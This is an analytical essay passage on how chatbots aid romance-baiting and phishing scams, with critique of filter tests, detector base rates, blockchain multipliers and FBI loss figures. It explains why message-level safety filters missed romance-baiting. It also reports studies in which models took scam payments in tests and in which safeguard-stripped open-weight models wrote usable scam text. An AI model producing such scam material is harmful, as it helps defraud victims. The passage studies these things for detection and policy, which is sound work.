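Gressel and colleagues also tested three content filters that developers can add to their products: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They could not ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues. Each covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues. For comparison, the researchers also generated dialogues for two other scams and ordinary chats.

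The filters read one message at a time, and a dialogue counted as flagged if any message set one off:

| Dialogues (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the flags on romance-baiting was correct, so the paper's abstract gives the detection rate as 0%. In one case, OpenAI's filter marked an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

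The OpenAI and Google filters' failure to detect romance-baiting is weak evidence about scam detection, because the companies built them mainly to find abusive language. They also missed every tax scam, in which a caller threatens the target. Llama Guard's failure on romance-baiting is more meaningful, because it is the only one of the filters with categories that cover fraud, and it worked well on the cruder scams.

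This failure is unsurprising because the dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money. They contained flattery, life stories and plans for the future, which also occur in real courtships, so a filter that flagged them would probably flag many couples too. The test included no genuine romances among the ordinary chats, so it could not measure how often that would happen.

Long conversations also give a filter more chances to make a mistake. OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged 47 of the 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each 210 to 350 turns long. If the errors were independent, that would be about one false alarm in every 1,000 to 1,700 messages. Even at that low rate, a couple who wrote to each other as often as the people in these dialogues would set off the filter in about one week out of five.

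More importantly, the filters were given only the finished chat, while an AI company can see what the worker typed to produce it. A worker may describe the persona, ask for a particular tone, or paste in messages that 40 targets wrote to the same persona. None of this appears in the dialogues. The test therefore shows that three 2025 filters could not detect romance-baiting from friendly messages, but it does not show that AI companies cannot detect it. Nobody outside the companies appears to have tested account-level monitoring.

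### Why a good detector still accuses mostly innocent people

Suppose an AI company has a million users, of whom 100 are scammers. It builds a detector that catches 95% of scammers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The detector flags 95 scammers and 9,999 innocent users:

share of flags that are correct = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

If the company banned everyone the detector flagged, more than 99% of them would be innocent. Having an investigator spend five minutes on each flag instead would take about 840 hours. For a service with a billion users and the same share of scammers, the number of innocent people banned and the hours of review would both be a thousand times as large.

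Llama Guard's results on tax scams lead to the same problem. If those 100 users were tax scammers, and the filter flagged 97.6% of them and 0.4% of other users, about 98 of its 4,100 flags (2.4%) would be correct. The 0.4% comes from one false alarm in 250 dialogues, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

Adding a second, independent kind of evidence usually helps more than improving the text detector. Suppose 60% of the scammers, but only 0.1% of other users, share a payment card or device with an account that the company has already banned. If the company investigates only the users who share one and whom the text detector also flags, it is left with 57 scammers and about ten innocent users.

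An outside tip can lead the company to a group of accounts with a higher share of scammers. For example, WhatsApp might report a phone number that leads the company to a cluster of 200 accounts, 50 of which belong to scammers. The same detector would flag about 48 of the scammers and one or two other accounts.

| Evidence | Scammers flagged | Others flagged | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, a million users | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
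| Detector plus a link to a banned account | 57 | 10 | 85% |
| Detector within a tipped-off cluster of 200 | 48 | 1–2 | 97% |

Requiring a link to a banned account improves the results but misses 38 of the 95 scammers, and the tip exposes only one operation. These numbers are invented, and real links are often less informative. Most of the insiders who discussed AI with Gressel and colleagues mentioned using a VPN, which can make thousands of unrelated people appear to share an IP address. There is no payment data for workers like Okindo who used the free version of ChatGPT.

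The calculation explains why AI companies rely so much on leads from investigators, messaging companies and outside researchers. It also suggests that sharing information may help more than adding another filter, because a tip that raises the share of scammers in a group from one in 10,000 to one in four helps identify them more than any plausible improvement in analyzing messages.

The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. A wrongful ban could cut a small business off from its software, while a mistaken warning on a target's phone irritates an honest person only briefly. A detector may therefore be accurate enough for warnings even if it is far too inaccurate for bans.

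### Identity checks for API customers

The identity checks that C4ADS recommends for API customers would mainly affect the vendors that build models into scam software.

C4ADS investigated two vendors, KT and 007TG. It found no registered company that matched the one KT claimed to be, so KT might have failed a check that its business existed if it had used its own name. 007TG's likely operator, HiSeven, was a Singapore company and could have passed the same check. A useful check would also have to cover what the customer's product does and who buys it.

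Scammers might also get past identity checks with forged or borrowed documents. Scam companies already buy sets of identity documents for $70 to $100. If an AI company accepted these, the check would be a serious obstacle for a captive worker but a trivial expense for a vendor. Resellers can make the checks useless unless they have to check their own customers. Chinese dating apps, for example, bought access to Claude through resellers.

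Identity checks are a tolerable burden for businesses that buy API access, but extending them to everyone who uses a free chatbot would be much worse. Refugees and undocumented migrants badly need translation and often lack the papers to pass a check. Chatbot companies would also hold copies of people's passports alongside their most private conversations, so a data breach would do more harm.

### Reading whole conversations

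Gressel and colleagues propose detectors that follow a conversation over weeks and look for typical patterns, such as quickly growing intimacy followed by talk of money. These detectors suit romance-baiting better than filters that read one message at a time, but they require someone to see the whole conversation.

AI companies often can't follow a scam conversation from start to finish because they see only the parts that a worker pastes in. After the worker hands the target over to a senior operator, that operator may use a different account or no model at all. A messaging company carries every message, but end-to-end encryption keeps it from reading them. A scam detector could run on the target's phone, where the messages are readable, and warn the target without sending anything to the company. This would protect privacy fairly well if people could choose whether to turn it on.

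Honest relationships can follow the same pattern. A nurse working abroad may meet someone online, fall in love within weeks and soon discuss sending money home or buying a house together. A scam detector trained mainly on conversations between native speakers might also mistake the stiff phrases of translated text for a script. Its developers would need to test it on conversations involving migrants and cross-border couples, because these most resemble scams.

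### Disclosure rules

Gressel and colleagues called for stronger disclosure requirements after seeing the results of the "Are you a bot?" test. The narrowest version would require a model to answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks whether it is an AI. This would not hinder translators or migrants, since the model does not speak for itself when it translates. It would mainly restrict fiction and role-play, where the user knows it is an AI and wants it to stay in character.

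A broader rule could require a label on every message that AI helped to write. A scammer's declaration of love and an immigrant's message to a landlord would then carry the same label. If half of all messages carried it, a target would learn very little from it, and some people would trust immigrants less because of it. Scam workers could also leave the label out when they copy the text, so the people who followed the rule would mostly be honest.

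### What happens when a safeguard works

How much a ban reduces a scammer's output depends on the best model the scammer can still use. In the earlier example, a worker sent 650 replies a shift with built-in translation and 1,080 when a model drafted each reply and checking it took ten seconds. Suppose the provider closes the account and the worker switches to a weaker open-weight model whose drafts take 20 seconds to check. The worker then sends 864 replies a shift, so the ban removes about half of the gain from the first model.

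Open-weight models with their safeguards removed seem good enough for many tasks. Mai and colleagues tested two of them and found that 22.5% of their responses were ready for a scammer to use, compared with 5.6% across all 14 models in the study. The one that gave the most usable material was a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. One of the modified models also wrote false life stories for dating profiles when asked.

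In Squire's test, the six open-weight models took money in advance in 76% of their conversations, compared with 40% for the four closed models. But the closed models varied so much that these averages are misleading. GPT-6.1 Sol Pro, a closed model, took the money about as often as the open-weight models Qwen and Nemotron, so a scammer could have replaced Opus or Grok without using an open-weight model.

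Use of an open-weight model can also be monitored when a hosting company runs it on its own servers. Squire reached the open-weight models through such companies, which have customers, payments and logs like any other provider. A small scam team would probably find this easier than buying and maintaining its own hardware. Hosting companies could close accounts and share tips too, although the original developer could not. Only a scam operation that runs the model on its own machines avoids these controls.

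Heiding and Lermen want governments to consider requiring threat monitoring and holding AI companies liable for losses caused by inadequate safeguards. Liability would give companies a stronger reason to look for scammers, but a court would have to decide whether the victim would have lost the money anyway. A company could argue that the scammer would have used a competitor's model or Google Translate, and in many cases it would probably be right. That argument is much weaker against a duty to monitor and share information, because a tip that leads the police to a compound is useful even if every worker there could have switched to another chatbot.

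## What scam messages, blockchain payments and loss figures show

If chatbots have made scammers much more productive, outsiders might see the effect without access to a scam compound or an AI company's logs. Scam messages should read differently, scammers' wallets should receive cryptocurrency faster, and victims should report larger losses. All three have happened since 2022, but other changes in the same years could explain much of this.

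### Estimating how many messages AI wrote

Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a model wrote a particular email. Software that guesses makes mistakes, but researchers can correct for the mistakes if they know how common they are. People wrote nearly all emails before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so any that a detector flags from before then are false positives. To learn how many AI-written emails the detector catches, researchers can generate some themselves. Then:

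share written by AI = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share of AI emails caught − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 5% of the old emails, 80% of the AI-written test emails and 35% of this month's emails, then AI wrote about 40% of this month's emails.

Wei Hao, a doctoral student at Columbia University, and colleagues calibrated three detectors of AI-written text on pre-ChatGPT emails, then applied them to hundreds of thousands of malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. By the end, AI wrote at least 51% of spam but only about 14% of business email compromise, in which a scammer typically asks a senior employee for a money transfer. The emails came from Barracuda, a security company that took part in the study and summarized it in *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025).

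The main weakness of this method is that human writing changes too. People pick up phrases from chatbots, and ordinary software polishes their grammar, so a false-positive rate measured in 2022 may be too low for 2025. If the true false-positive rate in the example had risen from 5% to 10%, the estimate would fall only from 40% to 36%. But if the detector flagged 15% of this month's emails, the same change would cut the estimate from 13% to 7%. The figure for spam is therefore less sensitive to this error than the one for business email compromise. The estimate can also be too low, because scammers who use newer models or remove typical AI phrases are harder to catch.

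Two companies that sell email security have also published estimates. Mimecast's *How ChatGPT Upended Email* (2024, later updated) covers email of all kinds. Baker and Cartier's *Phishing Trends Report* (2026) analyses phishing emails that got past filters and that employees reported to the training company Hoxhunt.

| Estimate | Emails covered | Share written with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Malicious emails that Barracuda detected | 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, April 2025 |
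| Mimecast | 2,000 emails a month, harmless or malicious | Up to 10% in a month, January 2022 to March 2025 |
| Baker and Cartier | Reported phishing that passed filters | Under 5% for most of 2025, 56% in December, 40% in January 2026 |

The December jump is hard to interpret. Hoxhunt's analysts looked for surface clues such as emojis, rounded buttons and neatly labelled sections in an email's code, but they don't report checking for these clues in emails from before ChatGPT. If the makers of one popular phishing kit redesigned their templates with a chatbot, thousands of emails could gain these features at once. November's sample was also smaller than December's.

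Other estimates are higher. *SoK*, an academic survey of AI-written phishing by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), repeats the security company KnowBe4's estimate of 82%. Kaseya, another vendor, cites unnamed industry research for a figure of 83%, according to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*. These may well be the same estimate, rounded differently.

There seems to be no comparable estimate for private romance-baiting chats. Many of those messages are too short to classify, and it is unclear how to classify a sentence that a worker wrote in Chinese and ChatGPT translated into English.

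### AI authorship and success

When spammers start running their drafts through ChatGPT, the share of AI-written spam rises even if no more people fall for it. In the Barracuda data, AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human ones, but were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of the same message, probably to get past filters or find the wording that drew the most clicks. Hao concluded that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails rather than change their strategy (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

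*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 people in which emails that a model had tailored to each recipient drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The gap was similar whether people or models had written the generic emails, so personalization increased clicks while AI authorship alone made little difference. The model also made personalization very cheap. Counts of AI-written email do not separate tailored messages from generic ones. Baker and Cartier found that automatic personalization was fairly common but still poor. Some emails arrived with the placeholder "##victimdomain##" where the company's name should have been.

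Phishing volume has not followed the AI share either. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, counted 3.8 million phishing sites in 2025 and 3.76 million in 2024 (APWG). In December 2025, when Hoxhunt's AI share rose fourteenfold, the number of sites rose by 3% from November and the number of distinct email campaigns fell by 6%. AI-written emails may therefore have mostly replaced older ones, although the two organizations see different samples. Phishing increased in 2026, and the 425,808 sites counted in June were the most in over three years. But the count was much higher in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, at 597,789 (APWG).

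Text messages are closer to how romance-baiting starts. Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected 175,430 scam exchanges that people had posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. Scams that try to start a conversation doubled every year on average, while those that push a link grew by 57% a year. The conversational scams rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, just as chatbots became widely available.

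We would expect this if language models had made conversation less work for scammers. However, Lu and Butler could not tell AI-written text from human text, and they point out that ready-made phishing kits spread in the same period. The kits are a weak explanation, since they should mostly help scams that rely on links. Changes in what people post seem more important. About 56% of the exchanges date from 2025, and the first year has only seven months of patchy data, which inflates the growth rates. News coverage of romance-baiting may also have prompted people to post wrong-number texts they would once have deleted.

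### Tracing payments to scam companies

A blockchain is a public record of payments in a cryptocurrency. It lists the amount, the time and the wallets involved, but not the wallets' owners. Analysts need outside information to start, such as a victim's report of the wallet address they paid. They then follow the money to other wallets and look for any they already know belong to, for example, an exchange, a money launderer or a software vendor.

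Jacqueline Burns Koven told a US Senate committee that tracing one payment can often reveal hundreds of other victims' payments, and sometimes the scam compound itself (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). She heads cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, a company that sells blockchain analysis. In one case, Chainalysis traced a ransom payment for a captive in KK Park to a wallet that also held hundreds of millions of dollars in scam proceeds.

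The same method can identify a vendor's customers. The Associated Press reported that TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, did this for the investigation into the software used in compounds and found that scammers who bought the AI-equipped tools took in tens of millions of dollars. This is good evidence that working scam operations paid for the software. But the total doesn't show how much the software earned them, because it includes money they would have taken anyway.

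Even $99 million would be about 0.2% of the $43.8 billion that OHCHR cites for the Mekong region. But TRM Labs could count only buyers whose payments it could trace, so the small share does not mean that few scammers used such tools.

### The 4.5-fold gap

Chainalysis compared scams whose wallets had paid AI vendors with scams that had no visible link to such vendors. The vendors were Chinese and often sold through Telegram. They offered face-swapping software and deepfake tools as well as language models.

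| Measure | Link to an AI vendor | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven infers from the extra transfers that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once. She also infers from the larger takings that AI makes the bigger scams more persuasive, but this is doubtful. Dividing daily takings by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. This is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it gives no sign that victims of AI-linked scams sent more money at a time.

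The bigger problem is selection. Large, rich operations are more likely to buy tools of any kind, so they would earn more than other scams even if the tools were useless. An invented industry has 100 large operations that take $5 million each and 900 small ones that take $500,000 each. Sixty of the large ones and 40 of the small ones buy an AI tool that has no effect at all:

- The 100 buyers take $320 million, or $3.2 million each.
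- The 900 others take $630 million, or $700,000 each.

The gap is 4.6-fold, slightly larger than the one Chainalysis found, and the tool caused none of it. Real tools probably do have some effect, but the comparison can't show whether the effect is large, small or zero.

Other figures in the same testimony suggest that selection effects are strong. By a similar comparison, scams that used phishing kits were 688 times as "effective in dollar terms" as regular scams, and those that used social media accounts bought in bulk were 238 times as effective. The kits alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. The regular scams probably include many tiny or failed ones whose operators never bought anything.

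Analysts also have more chances to find a payment to an AI vendor when an operation makes thousands of transfers than when it makes 20, which adds to the bias. But the comparison group includes scams that use AI. Burns Koven notes that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, and workers like Okindo used ChatGPT without paying. If most of the "unlinked" scams also use chatbots, the comparison could understate the technology's effect.

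### How a multiplier spreads

News reports soon dropped the figure's qualifications. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* reports that AI-enabled scams were 4.5 times more profitable than traditional ones, but Chainalysis compared revenue and did not know the scammers' costs. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes the gap as the same operation reaching more people and getting more of them to pay, but Chainalysis compared different operations and did not measure what share of targets paid.

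International bodies such as Interpol and UN agencies also publish multipliers for AI-enabled fraud, and readers may trust these numbers more because of their source. A multiplier of 4.5 in an official report is a second piece of evidence only if the organization collected its own data. If it took the number from Chainalysis, the number has the same selection problem. The multiplier's meaning also depends on whether it measures revenue, profit, victims or the number of scams. A rise in deepfake advertisements, for example, doesn't show that scammers' income rose.

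### What before-and-after data could show

Wallet records could support a much better comparison, because they date each purchase. Analysts could follow the same operations for several months before and after they first paid an AI vendor, and compare them with operations of similar size that had not bought anything yet:

effect = change in buyers' takings − change in similar non-buyers' takings

If buyers went from $100,000 to $150,000 a month while similar operations went from $100,000 to $130,000, the estimated effect would be $20,000 a month. Looking at the buyers alone would suggest $50,000.

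This would still mislead if companies tend to buy software just as they hire more workers. The closure of a vendor such as 007TG is a better test because it affects growing and shrinking customers on the same day. Analysts could compare its customers' income with that of KT's customers, although the collapse of Tudou Guarantee at about the same time might have reduced scammers' income whatever software they used.

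Blockchain data is sensitive enough to show short interruptions in scam payments. Chainalysis found that since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday, after adjusting for trends and seasons. The dip suggests that these scams still depended on people who take the week off. If software took over more of the work, the dip should shrink from year to year, so measuring it would be an easy, though imperfect, way to track automation. It is imperfect because the people on holiday might be senior operators or money launderers rather than the workers who write the messages.

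### Record totals that keep changing

Chainalysis estimates that cryptocurrency scams took at least $14 billion in 2025 and expects the total to exceed $17 billion once it has identified more wallets. Either total would be a record, but revisions make the trend hard to measure. The company first put the 2024 total at $9.9 billion and later raised it to $12 billion, according to ForkLog. The 17% rise in PYMNTS's headline matches the increase from the revised 2024 total to the first 2025 estimate. The increase between the first estimates for the two years is 41%.

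The revisions for earlier years may be even larger. In August 2022, Chainalysis counted $1.6 billion in scam revenue for the first seven months of that year, far less than in the same months of 2021 (Fortune (2022)). It now estimates over $12 billion for each of the past five years, including 2022. A researcher who compared the early 2022 figure with a later year's would have found a very large apparent effect of ChatGPT that came mostly from better tracing.

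ForkLog also reports that the average loss per victim rose from $782 to $2,764 in 2025. If that average covers the same scams as the totals, the number of victims fell by about 60%. We would expect the number to rise if AI mainly helped scammers reach more people, though a change in the mix of scams could explain the fall.

### What victims report to the authorities

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted complaints mentioning AI for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, out of a total of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses (PPC Land). That is 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses. For investment scams, the category that covers much of romance-baiting, complaints mentioning AI accounted for $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost, or about 7%, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime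 stats*.

The FBI warns that these numbers may be too low, and they almost certainly undercount the use of AI in written conversations. A victim may notice a strange face on a video call but cannot tell that ChatGPT translated the messages. Other complaints may mention AI only because the scammers advertised an "AI trading" system. Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not measure how much it helped the scammers.

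The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700. This is not good evidence that AI makes victims pay more, because investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI, made up 71% of the AI-related losses but only 41% of all losses.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects its own reports from consumers, estimates that fraud cost Americans nearly $200 billion in 2024, according to the Associated Press. The estimate is much higher than the $12.5 billion in losses reported that year (C4ADS) because it adjusts for people who never report. It implies that victims report only about one dollar in 16. If they reported one in five, the total would be $62.5 billion. The estimate also covers all types of consumer fraud, including scams unrelated to AI or compounds.

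### Losses before and after ChatGPT

The FBI's annual totals go back far enough to compare the years before and after chatbots. The changes below are calculated from the rounded amounts.

| Year | All reported losses | Change | Investment scams | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | | $0.3 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% | $1.5 billion | about fivefold |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% | $3.3 billion | +120% |
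| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% | $4.6 billion | +39% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% | $6.6 billion | +43% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% | $8.6 billion | +30% |

In percentage terms, losses grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any real influence, but the two largest dollar increases came in 2024 and 2025. People who argue that AI transformed the scam business can cite the dollar amounts and sceptics can cite the percentages, but we can't infer from either what losses would have been without chatbots.

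November 2022 may also be the wrong dividing line. If compounds only adopted ChatGPT widely in late 2024, as the interviews with insiders suggest, the effect should appear mainly in 2025. Growth was slower that year than in 2024, but large raids could have held losses down.

Several other causes also pushed losses up. Cryptocurrency prices recovered strongly in 2023 and 2024, which made investment pitches more believable and victims' coins worth more. The compounds' workforce had already grown enormously by mid-2023, and new workers take time to start bringing in money. Scammers also bought social media ads on a huge scale.

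Loss figures also depend on how many victims report their losses. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The number rose by 17% in 2025, while the average loss per complaint rose by about 7%. Most of the increase in losses therefore came from the rise in complaints. Either there were more victims or a larger share of them contacted the FBI.

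Americans aged 60 and over account for about two thirds of the total increase in reported losses, although they are a minority of the population. They reported losing $7.7 billion in 2025 (AARP), up from nearly $4.9 billion. Chatbots could be part of the reason if scammers used them to pursue richer targets, but so could cryptocurrency ATMs, growing retirement savings or campaigns that encourage older victims to report scams.

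Comparing countries might reveal more than comparing years. If better translation is a large part of what chatbots offer scammers, losses should have risen faster since 2023 in countries such as Finland or Hungary, whose languages few scam workers speak, than in Ireland or New Zealand. Cryptocurrency prices and raids would affect both groups, so they could not easily explain a difference. Researchers would need loss figures that each country had collected in the same way since at least 2020, and would have to check whether scammers had also begun buying more advertisements in the smaller languages.
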